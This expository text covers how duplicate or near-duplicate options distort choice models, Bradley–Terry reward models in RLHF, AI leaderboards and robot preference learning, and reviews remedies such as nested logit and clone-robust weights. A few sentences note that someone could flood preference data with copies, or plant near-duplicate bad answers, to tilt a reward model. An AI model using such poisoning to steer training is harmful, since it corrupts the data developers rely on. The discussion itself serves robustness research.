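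Such circles can arise even when every individual is consistent. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, construct a population in which each person follows the Luce rule, with these values:

| Response | 40% of people | 30% of people | 30% of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| b | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| c | 1 | 100 | 10 |

With one copy of each response, a has 1.09 wins, b has 1.00 and c has 0.91. If we add an identical copy of c, b rises to 1.64, a to 1.54 and each copy of c to 1.41, so b overtakes a. The extra copy helps b more than a because b beats c 64 per cent of the time, whereas a beats c only 45 per cent of the time. Someone who wanted b to win could therefore add copies of c to the data.

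Near-copies also enter the data unintentionally. Halpern and colleagues note that language models tend to produce a few basic answers in many wordings, so the number of versions of each answer depends on how the developer sampled the responses. A developer can merge exact copies before fitting the scores, but paraphrases are harder to find.

### Lists of more than two responses

The red-bus problem arises directly when developers ask people to choose from longer lists. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, showed that it can reverse what a reward model learns. For the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", they collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. A simulated judge, also GPT-4, looked for an informative answer 70 per cent of the time and a concise one 30 per cent of the time. It picked a GPT-4 answer in about 70 per cent of cases,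 however many GPT-4 answers were on the list.

When each training list had one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, the reward model picked the preferred response in about 70 per cent of test pairs. When each list had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it did so in less than 50 per cent, and it tended to score the less popular GPT-3.5 answers higher.

Three GPT-4 answers that split 70 per cent of the choices evenly get about 23 per cent each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30 per cent. A Luce rule fitted to those shares gives the GPT-3.5 answer 9/7 of the value of each GPT-4 answer, which is a reward advantage of 0.25.

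Xu and colleagues also derived when this happens in a simplified world with two kinds of response, where people who want one kind are indifferent among its members. Given enough data, the trained model writes only the less popular kind if the share of people who prefer the popular kind is smaller than that kind's average share of the responses on lists that contain both. For lists of two, that average is always one half, so the trained model writes the popular kind. If the original model writes the popular kind 80 per cent of the time, the average is 60 per cent for lists of three and 66 per cent for lists of four. With lists of four, the trained model would therefore write only the less popular kind even if 60 per cent of people preferred the other. The more often the original model writes the popular kind, the more copies of it compete on each list, and the lower each one scores.

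Pitis summarises this work as showing that the Bradley–Terry assumption misranks responses when one category has many near-duplicates. This summary is broader than the result, because standard reward learning ranked the two kinds of response correctly when people compared pairs. With only two kinds, a Bradley–Terry model has a single probability to match and can match it exactly. Copies distort pairwise fitting in the examples with A, B and C because preferences among those three kinds of response form a cycle.

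Xu and colleagues suggest, with reservations, turning each choice from a longer list into several pairwise choices. The obvious conversion, counting the chosen answer as the winner over each of the others, doesn't help in their own example. Out of 100 lists, the GPT-3.5 answer is chosen 30 times and beats three GPT-4 answers each time, for 90 wins. A GPT-4 answer is chosen 70 times and beats the GPT-3.5 answer once each time, for 70 wins. The fitted reward gap is ln(90/70), or 0.25 in favour of GPT-3.5, the same as before. Asking people to compare pairs from the start avoids the problem, because each judgment then counts once.

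Two other methods fail even with pairs of responses. Inclusive learning uses the language model's own probabilities as the values in the Luce rule. If 60 per cent of people prefer the first kind of response, training makes each response of that kind 1.5 times as probable as each of the second kind. If there are 10 possible responses of the first kind and 100 of the second, the model writes the first kind with probability 15/115, or 13 per cent. The related method of sequence likelihood calibration has the same defect. Xu and colleagues expect both methods to favour long answers, because a thousand-word answer can be worded in more ways than a ten-word one.

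Pitis recommends nested logit as the remedy. In the Oppenheimer example, the three GPT-4 answers would form a nest, and their estimated reward advantage over the GPT-3.5 answer would be ln(7/3) − λ·ln 3. This is −0.25 at λ = 1, the mistaken figure above, and 0.85 at λ = 0. The ranking is correct for any λ below 0.77, so a rough estimate of λ would be enough. In 2026 Pitis wrote that, to his knowledge, RLHF with nested or cross-nested logit was an open direction.

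### Giving crowded responses less weight

Procaccia and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry model but change how much each comparison counts. They aim for clone robustness, which means that adding a near-copy of a response should barely change the scores. Formally, for any tolerance there must be some distance such that, when a response is added within that distance of an existing one, no existing score changes by more than the tolerance and the two neighbours' scores are within the tolerance of each other. The standard method is not clone robust, as the example with two copies of c shows.

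In the revised method, each response gets a weight equal to the fraction of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. LESS, described earlier, also discounts options that have many similar neighbours, but it does so by adding up the similarities instead of measuring this fraction.

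Suppose the possible responses fill a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain responses at three of its corners. The response at the middle corner has a weight of 0.25, and the other two have 0.375 each. If a fourth response is added at a distance of 0.1 from one of those two, the new response has a weight of 0.395, its neighbour's weight drops to 0.025, and the other two responses have weights of 0.34 and 0.24. The new response and its neighbour have a combined weight of 0.42, a little more than the 0.375 that the original had alone, so the rest of the data keeps most of its influence.

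The revised scores rank responses by their weighted win rate. In the example, suppose A, B and C each have a weight of one third, and the three copies of B split B's third. If a comparison of a response with itself counts as a tie, B's weighted win rate is 0.57 and A's is 0.52 whether there is one copy of B or three, so B stays first.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is clone-robust if people value nearby responses similarly. This condition is hard to meet for text. For example, "Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize" and "Oppenheimer never won a Nobel Prize" differ by one word, and a method that places them close together treats a false answer and a true one as near-copies. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only relative to a chosen measure of distance, so the designer has to choose how to measure closeness instead of detecting duplicates.

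In a small test, Procaccia and colleagues used a language model to write descriptions of Paris and to play three types of reader, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. They trained reward models on two datasets, one with added near-copies and one without. The standard method gave romance the highest average reward without the near-copies and art the highest with them. The weighted method gave about the same rewards on both datasets.

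The test used one prompt and simulated readers, and its descriptions fell into more sharply separated topics than ordinary ones would. Procaccia and colleagues say that the test doesn't show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice. The theorem also assumes many comparisons for every pair, whereas the test had only one data point for each description. They took the space of possible responses to be a cube with hundreds of dimensions. Most points in such a cube probably correspond to no sensible text, so the territory around a response may be a poor measure of how distinctive it is.

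### Lotteries over AI models

Public leaderboards such as LMArena use the same statistics to rank AI models. People vote between two models' answers, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the votes produces the ranking. Developers often release several closely related versions of a model, so near-copies are easy to add. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the ranking with a set of probabilities over the models.

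A maximal lottery gives each model a probability such that a model drawn from the lottery wins at least half the time against any opponent. If A, B and C above are models, the lottery gives A 67 per cent, B 11 per cent and C 22 per cent. Against B, for example, the drawn model wins with probability 0.67 × 0.60 + 0.11 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.20, or one half. If three identical copies of B enter the leaderboard, they share B's 11 per cent and the other probabilities stay the same.

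The lottery is invariant to exact copies, but a near-copy can change it a great deal, and Halpern and colleagues state that this holds however close the copy is. Suppose B beats A by 50.1 to 49.9, so the lottery puts all its probability on B. Now add a version of B that loses to A and beats the original B, both by that same margin. The three responses form a cycle with equal margins, so the lottery gives each of them one third, and A's probability rises from 0 to 33 per cent.

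Khalaf and colleagues propose their own version, the robust lottery, which maximises the worst win rate across different groups of voters. They prove that adding copies of a model leaves every other model's probability unchanged if the copies do no better than the original against any opponent. This result doesn't cover the case just described, because there the new version of the model beats the old one.

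Ordinary ratings may still be good enough for many purposes. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of ranking agents from limited data, using simulated results and scores from programs that play Atari games. Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale, reliably reduced ranking errors despite their known theoretical flaws. This is evidence that Elo uses data efficiently, but not that its rankings would resist distortion if someone added copies.

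### A clone test on one decision model

The methods above assume a rule for how people choose. Language models can also choose from a list, and researchers can test them more thoroughly than they can test people. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) of the firm AltSlate Labs tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before making 299,463 calls to one version of the model.

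The tasks were to classify customer requests and news stories. For each text, the researchers took the right label and the strongest wrong label, then added a third. In the clone test, the third label was a paraphrase of the wrong one. Under the Luce rule, adding the paraphrase lowers the right label's probability. The researchers interpreted elimination by aspects as predicting that the right label keeps its probability and the two wrong labels split the rest evenly.

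| | Right label | Wrong label, original wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the paraphrase | 0.656 | 0.344 | – |
| Luce prediction | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Even-split prediction | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| Observed | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

The right label lost less than two percentage points, while the Luce rule predicted a loss of about 17. The degree of substitution, measured as it was earlier for tea and coffee, is about 0.9. But the paraphrase received only a third of the two wordings' combined probability, so the researchers classed the result as intermediate between the two models, using a rule they had set in advance.

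That verdict probably understates how well elimination by aspects does. The model requires an even split only if the two wordings are equally good, and a paraphrase may fit the text less well than the original label. If the right label has an aspect with value 1, the two wordings share an aspect with value 0.452, and the original and the paraphrase also have their own aspects with values 0.072 and 0.038, the model reproduces all the observed averages. Fitting three averages with three values doesn't test the model, but the uneven split doesn't count against it.

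The researchers ran the same test on Kev-4B, a model that scores each option separately and then rescales the scores to add up to 1. Its choices nearly followed the Luce rule. Adding the paraphrase barely changed the odds between the original two labels, while the odds of the right label against both wordings of the wrong label together fell by a factor of 1.75, close to the factor of 2 that the rule predicts for an exact copy. Kev-4B also lost the most accuracy with long lists. On the texts where the two labels were in real competition, its accuracy fell from 75 to 58 per cent when the researchers added 253 labels from unrelated subjects, while Jev's fell from 73 to 63 per cent.

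However, Jev doesn't follow elimination by aspects in general. Adding a label from an unrelated subject, which received about 0.1 per cent of the probability, typically changed the odds between the original two labels by a factor of about 1.2, after allowing for random variation between calls. No random utility model that satisfies regularity should do this, because the other options can lose only as much probability as the new one gains. If the wrong label had a probability of 5 per cent, for example, the odds could change by only about 2 per cent. With 255 options on the list, the typical change was a factor of 2.7.

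The paraphrase result is an average over 547 texts for which both labels had at least a 5 per cent chance. It covers one version of one model, on tasks with a right answer, which may differ from choices that express a preference. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and another checked the analysis. The raw data are available only on request.

Rajput and colleagues also asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option. This nearly eliminated the effect of the rest of the list, which changed the ratio of two options' "yes" probabilities by no more than about 2 per cent. But choosing the option with the highest "yes" probability gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than letting Jev choose from the list.

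## What counts as a duplicate

To run the clone test on Jev, Rajput and colleagues paired each wrong label with a fixed paraphrase to serve as its copy. They checked the paraphrases with an embedding, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For 69 of the 2,500 paraphrases, the numbers were closer to those of the right label than to those of the label it paraphrased, and the researchers left these out of the main test. Two reasonable ways of identifying copies therefore gave different results for about 3 per cent of the paraphrases, even though the labels were only a few words long.

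### Five criteria

The corrections for copies in the earlier sections rely on five different criteria.

- Same description: the recorded properties of the two options match. McFadden's housing model can merge dwellings with the same observed features, and path-size logit treats two routes as copies to the extent that they share streets.
- Same reward-relevant features: the options match in everything that enters the person's reward. *LESS is More* starts from this criterion, on the grounds that such trajectories are practically equivalent.
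- Same outcome: the options lead to the same result. Gul and colleagues use this for decisions in stages, and Holtzman and colleagues use a version of it when they treat "computer" and "PC" as one answer.
- Interchangeable in choices: swapping one option for the other leaves the probabilities of the remaining options unchanged, and so does adding one to a menu that has the other. This is close to the formal definition behind the attribute rule.
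- Judged similar: people say that the options are alike, or an embedding places them close together. Procaccia and colleagues need a distance of this kind to give crowded responses less weight.

Some models combine an outcome-based definition with evidence from purchases. *Demand Transfer Estimation at Scale via Restricted Logit Modeling* (2026), which presents a model for retailers, defines substitutes as products that serve a similar need but identifies them from purchases. Earlier work treated two items as likely substitutes if the same customer repeatedly bought both under similar conditions. This evidence can mislead, because customers also repeatedly buy products that go together, such as bread and butter.

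The criteria disagree on cases that are easy to construct:

| Case | Same description | Same reward-relevant features | Same outcome | Interchangeable in choices | Judged similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue bus, for someone who cares about colour | No | No | Yes | No | Depends on the question |
| Equally good paths on opposite sides of an obstacle | No | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
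| Two identical bus lines with staggered timetables | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only when swapped | Yes |
| Neighbours in a long chain of similar options | Nearly | Nearly | Nearly | Nearly | Yes |
| Two answers with the same meaning and different tone | No | Only if tone doesn't matter | Yes | Only if tone doesn't matter | Usually |

### Colour, sides and waiting times

Whether two options are duplicates can depend on who is choosing. For example, a commuter who rides only blue buses might always drive when the choices are a car and a red bus, but drive half the time once a blue bus is added. An analyst who treated the buses as duplicates because they have the same fare and speed would wrongly predict no change for this commuter. The same prediction would be correct for a neighbour who ignores colour.

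Suppose a town contains both kinds of commuter. Ninety per cent ignore colour and split evenly between driving and taking a bus. The other 10 per cent ride only blue buses, taking one half the time when they can and otherwise driving. Adding the blue bus lowers the car's share from 55 to 50 per cent. The Luce rule predicts 38 per cent, so the degree of substitution is about 0.7. An analyst might conclude that people find the buses 70 per cent alike, although nobody in the town does.

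The staggered bus lines also give a degree of substitution of 0.7, but for a different reason. In the earlier example, the car's share fell from 50 to 45 per cent when a second line halved the wait. These commuters regard the buses as completely interchangeable and are responding to the better service. A more accurate model lists one option, "whichever bus comes first", and gives it a higher reward. The analyst can check this by running both buses at the same minute. If the car's share returns to 50 per cent, the buses are duplicates.

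Paths on opposite sides of an obstacle are a problem for the criterion in *LESS is More*. The researchers asked people to take a short path that avoided the obstacle. The one left path and the three right paths had the same length and number of turns, so all four are duplicates by the features that the instructions mention. Each would then have a similarity count of 4, the counts would cancel, and LESS would predict that about a quarter of people go left, as the Boltzmann model does. LESS did better than that only because the researchers set the left path's count to 1 and each right path's count to 3, which treats the side as part of what makes paths similar, although it wasn't part of the stated goal.

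The observed 41 per cent suggests that they were right to do so, and that what people care about can differ from what they group together. *LESS is More* accepts this, and reports that LESS still beat the Boltzmann model in a simulation where such extra features shaped people's choices and the robot didn't know about them. People also favoured one of the right paths over the other two, so those paths weren't perfectly interchangeable.

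### Chains of near-copies

A shop sells coffee, decaffeinated coffee, decaffeinated tea, ordinary tea, iced tea, lemonade and sparkling water. Each drink is a fair substitute for the next, but few people would accept sparkling water in place of coffee. As with the robot paths a millimetre apart, grouping every pair of close substitutes puts all seven drinks in one group, and any boundary that prevents this separates two close substitutes. A yes-or-no indicator for each pair, like the one in *Demand Transfer Estimation*, avoids this problem because it doesn't form groups, but it still jumps from 0 to 1 at some cut-off.

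Choice experiments have the same problem. Suppose replacing any drink in the chain with its neighbour changes a rival product's share by two percentage points. A study with a margin of error of five points would find no difference between any two neighbours, even though replacing the drink at one end of the chain with the drink at the other would change the rival's share by twelve points.

The alternative is to share weight among options according to how similar they are. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives a way to do this for benchmarks that average a model's scores on many tasks, some of them nearly the same. Each point in the space around the options divides one unit of weight equally among all the options within a fixed radius, and an option's final weight is its share of the total.

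The same weights can go into a choice rule. Suppose several equally good paths cross a wide hall, one far to the left and the rest in a group on the right, and the radius is 50 centimetres. The lone path then gets the votes from a strip 100 centimetres wide, and the group gets the votes from a strip 100 centimetres wider than the group.

| Paths on the right | Luce rule, P(lone path) | All right paths merged | Weights by voting |
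|---|---|---|---|
| 11 paths spread over 10 cm | 8% | 50% | 48% |
| 11 paths spread over 1 m | 8% | 50% | 33% |
| 101 paths spread over 1 m | 1% | 50% | 33% |

The group's weight depends on how much ground it covers and hardly at all on how many paths the planner lists. The analyst still has to choose the radius. With a radius of 5 centimetres, the eleven paths spread over a metre no longer overlap, so the lone path is back at 8 per cent.

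Berriaud and Wattenhofer also found that a rule that always gives a group of copies exactly the weight of the original must react sharply to tiny changes in the options. Suppose one option is isolated and three others form a tight cluster that shares half the total weight. If the three are equally far apart, symmetry gives each a third of that half, or 1/6. If two of them are almost identical and the third is slightly off, the pair should count as one option, so the third gets 1/4 and the other two get 1/8 each. As the cluster shrinks, these two arrangements become arbitrarily similar, but their weights stay different.

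They chose smoothness. In their method, adding a copy can take weight from other nearby options, but not from distant ones. They criticise Procaccia and colleagues' weights because close neighbours can receive very different amounts, as in the earlier example of 0.395 and 0.025.

### Same meaning, different tone

Two answers to a grieving customer may state the same refund policy, one curtly and one kindly. Halpern and colleagues regard differences in paraphrasing, order of explanation and length as mostly surface variation, which a reward model usually isn't meant to capture. But people may choose an answer for its length. The simulated judge in the Oppenheimer experiment picked answers for being informative or concise, so a developer who merged long and short versions of a correct answer would have erased that preference.

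Comparing each answer with a third that offers a different policy is a better way to decide whether to merge them than asking people which of the two they prefer. Perhaps 95 per cent prefer the kind one, but its advantage could be small, like the ten-cent discount between two buses, and decisive only because everything else is equal. If the kind answer beats the third 52 per cent of the time and the curt one 48, tone matters little and the two are near-copies. If the figures are 80 and 30, tone accounts for much of the value, and merging the answers would hide most of what people want.

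### The circularity argument

These cases suggest that correcting for copies may be impossible in principle:

1. To correct for copies, an observer has to know which options the person finds similar.
2. Which options the person finds similar depends on what the person cares about.
3. What the person cares about is what the observer is trying to infer.

The observer would then need the result of the inference before starting it. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) describes a closely related problem. A robot that represents the world differently from a person may infer the wrong reward, and the paper argues that designers can't expect the two representations to match on their own.

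An observer doesn't always need to know how similar the options are. Options that the person can't tell apart are duplicates whatever the person values. A researcher who controls the menu can also avoid duplicates by offering only one car and one bus at a time. Neither approach helps with demonstrations, where the menu is every motion the person could have made.

Similarity depends only partly on preference. One person may want a robot to keep a cup near a laptop and another may want it far away, but both will agree that trajectories passing 10 and 15 centimetres from the laptop are alike and that one passing at 80 centimetres is different. They need to agree on which features are relevant, but they can disagree about whether closer is better. So an observer can learn which options a person finds similar without knowing which ones the person prefers.

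The strength of a preference is harder to separate from judgments of similarity. One trajectory might pass 10 centimetres from the laptop and 10 above the table, a second might pass 30 centimetres higher, and a third 30 centimetres further from the laptop. Whether the second or the third is more like the first depends on how much weight the person gives to height and to distance from the laptop, which is what the observer wanted to infer. The person's answer to the similarity question is therefore also evidence about those weights.

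Complete knowledge of the reward would not be enough to identify duplicates either. People seem to group paths around the obstacle by side even when neither side is better. Similarity and reward are therefore two unknowns that partly constrain each other, and choices from one menu cannot determine both.

### What one menu can't settle

If every option on a menu has a positive probability, we can set each option's value equal to its probability, and the Luce rule will reproduce the data exactly because the values add up to 1. So choices from a single menu can never violate the rule, however many copies the menu contains.

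They can't contradict a correction for copies either. Give each option any similarity count D(x) at all, as LESS does, and set β to 1. The rewards

R(x) = ln P(x) + ln D(x)

then reproduce the same probabilities, because dividing by the count cancels the added term. Each set of similarity counts has its own set of rewards, and all of them fit perfectly.

The rewards an observer infers from the same choices can favour opposite options, depending on whether the observer treats similar options as copies. Suppose a commuter can drive or take any of ten equally good buses, and drives on a quarter of mornings. If the observer treats the buses as copies, the commuter chose "bus" over "car" three times in four and so prefers buses. If the observer treats them as ten distinct options, each bus gets 7.5 per cent of the choices, so the car is worth 3.3 times as much as any one bus.

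Removing nine of the buses would show whether they were copies or distinct options. The commuter would still drive a quarter of the time if the buses were copies, but 77 per cent of the time if they were distinct.

A single menu can test the model if the reward is restricted. If reward may depend only on cost and travel time, for example, the model has fewer free parameters than there are shares, so it can fail to fit them. But a poor fit might mean that the rewards have the wrong form or that the similarities are wrong, and we can't tell which from the data.

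Varying the menu isn't always enough to measure similarity. On a menu of two, LESS gives both options the same count, 1 plus their similarity, so the count cancels and the similarity doesn't affect choices. With three options there are three similarities to find, but choices from the full menu supply only two independent ratios of counts. An analyst has to add an assumption, for instance that the car resembles neither bus, to calculate the similarity between the buses.

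Asking people for a second choice is an easy way to vary the menu. Compiani, Morozov and Seiler (2025), in *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data*, asked people to pick one of ten books as they would in a real bookshop, then removed that book and asked them to pick from the other nine. In the earlier two-bus example, the Luce rule implies that two-thirds of the red-bus riders would name the car second, but if the buses are copies, all of them would name the blue bus.

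However, second choices can reflect lasting tastes as well as similarity. A reader who picks one thriller and then another may regard the two as interchangeable, or may like thrillers and see each as a separate book. As with the commuters' lasting tastes and passing moods, we can tell these explanations apart only by observing the same reader's choices from several menus.

### Learning similarity along with value

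Compiani and colleagues used the second choices only as a check. They estimated their models from first choices, with random prices and a random order on the page, in these steps:

1. Turn each book's cover, description and reviews into lists of numbers with existing embedding programs.
2. Reduce the lists to the few directions in which the books differ most.
3. Add these directions to a mixed logit model as if they were attributes, so that readers can differ in how much they like each one.
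4. Keep only the directions that improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters.

The embedding supplies candidate dimensions of similarity, and people's choices determine which of them matter. This partly answers the circularity argument, because the analyst doesn't have to know in advance what readers care about. The model built on reviews predicted second choices better than a mixed logit model with the usual recorded attributes. It improved on that model by about as much as that model improved on plain logit, and adding the usual attributes to the reviews brought no further improvement.

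The researchers also applied the method to 40 product categories on Amazon. Text sometimes worked best even for products like clothing, where pictures would seem more relevant, so a designer's intuition about what makes products alike may be a poor guide. The researchers caution that embeddings are only correlated with substitution, so the method is less suitable for predicting what happens when a seller redesigns a product.

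*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) uses people's preferences to adjust how a robot represents what it sees. The method gets both similarity and value from these preferences, so they must cover enough different situations to distinguish the two.

### Asking people what is similar

Another reply to the circularity argument is to collect separate data on similarity. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed people three robot trajectories and asked which two were most alike. They trained a neural network to represent each trajectory as a short list of numbers, with the chosen pair closer to each other than to the third. The robot then learned each person's reward from pairwise preferences, using those numbers as features.

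In simulation, the method recovered the true features better than the alternatives once it had enough answers. For a robot arm whose trajectories each consisted of 2,037 numbers, 100 answers weren't enough, but 1,000 were. In a study where ten people gave 100 answers each, the learned numbers predicted the true features twice as well as those from an untrained network, and the robot predicted people's preferences better. The method worked about as well for a person whose similarity answers weren't used in training, which suggests that people can share the work of teaching it.

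The improvement was much smaller than in simulation. The study told people which two features mattered to make the task easier, but some still struggled to trade one off against the other. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may therefore depend partly on preferences, as the example of height and the laptop would suggest. They also didn't use the learned similarity to correct for copies, since the robot compared only two trajectories at a time, and they did not test whether judged similarity predicts how options compete on longer menus.

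Economists have come closer to testing that. In *Triplet Embeddings for Demand Estimation*, Magnolfi, McClure and Sorensen (2025) asked people in an online survey whether one product was closer to a second or a third, and used the answers to estimate how breakfast cereals compete. Compiani and colleagues prefer existing text and images, mainly because the survey costs money for every new category.

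Similarity judgments also change with the question. Someone asked to pick the odd one out of a red bus, a blue bus and a blue car could reasonably name the car or the red bus. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025), researchers specified the basis for comparison by telling people comparing video clips to "focus on what the people are doing". *VICE* (2022) suggests that when people match items to a reference object, that object may influence which features they consider. It speculates that asking about three items at once reduces this problem, because a single feature is unlikely to matter for all three pairs.

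*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) traces the issue to Tversky's 1977 argument that similarity can't be a distance because people's judgments depend on context and aren't symmetric. People may find A more like B than B like A. LESS requires a symmetric measure, so it can't represent this asymmetry. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can match human judgments well if the weight on each dimension changes with the context. A designer who wants to correct for copies should therefore ask about similarity in the setting where people will make the choice.

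A more recent method, *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), learns from what people looked at while designing signals for a robot, without asking them any questions. It learns features that place the trajectories a person explored close together and far from the ones the person ignored. This requires no extra effort from the person, but two trajectories can both be worth exploring without being duplicates.

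### Comparing whole trajectories

*LESS is More* suggests that a designer without a reliable list of features can measure the distance between whole trajectories. This separates the left path from the right ones even if no one has listed "side" as a feature.

Whole-trajectory distance also counts differences that people don't care about. Two motions may both keep a cup upright and away from a laptop but put the arm in very different positions, and two nearly identical motions may differ in whether the cup tilts. The cup's tilt contributes only a few of the 2,037 numbers that describe a trajectory in the arm simulation, so most of the distance comes from the other numbers. If nearly all trajectories are about equally far apart, their similarity counts are about equal, and LESS makes about the same predictions as the Boltzmann model.

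### Merging too much or too little

When an observer can't find out whether options are copies, the sensible choice depends on the cost of each mistake. Take a car and ten equally good buses. The observer can wrongly list copies as separate options or wrongly merge distinct ones:

| | Copies listed separately | Distinct options merged |
|---|---|---|
| Actual probability of driving | 50% | 9% |
| Predicted probability of driving | 9% | 50% |
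| Reward inferred from the actual choices, β = 1 | Car ahead by 2.3 | Buses ahead by 2.3 |

The two errors are the same size but in opposite directions. An observer can reduce the worst-case error by assuming partial substitution. A nested logit model with λ = 0.5 predicts that 24 per cent will drive, and its inferred reward gap is wrong by 1.15 in either case. Partial substitution is a reasonable default when evidence is limited, particularly because both direct tests gave intermediate results, with a degree of substitution of about 0.7 for the paths and 0.9 for Jev's paraphrases.

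Listing copies separately can cause a larger error than merging distinct options. Software can generate thousands of variations on a trajectory or a sentence, and each one listed separately adds to the error. The error from merging is limited by the number of options that people see as distinct. Merging too little is usually the greater danger when a computer generates the menu. When a person writes a short menu, each option is probably there for a reason, so merging too much is usually the greater danger.

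Merging also discards information about preferences within the group. If a developer gives the kind and curt answers a single score, training on that score won't favour the kind one, even if 95 per cent of people prefer it. Someone can exploit this by writing a bad answer that the embedding places next to a good one, just as someone can exploit a failure to merge duplicates by flooding the data with copies.

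The analyst can at least keep the merging reversible by recording options separately and grouping them only in the model. The analyst can then try several groupings, see how much the conclusions change, and revise the groupings when choices from a new menu arrive. If a transport survey records only "bus", the analyst cannot use it to find out whether commuters cared about colour.
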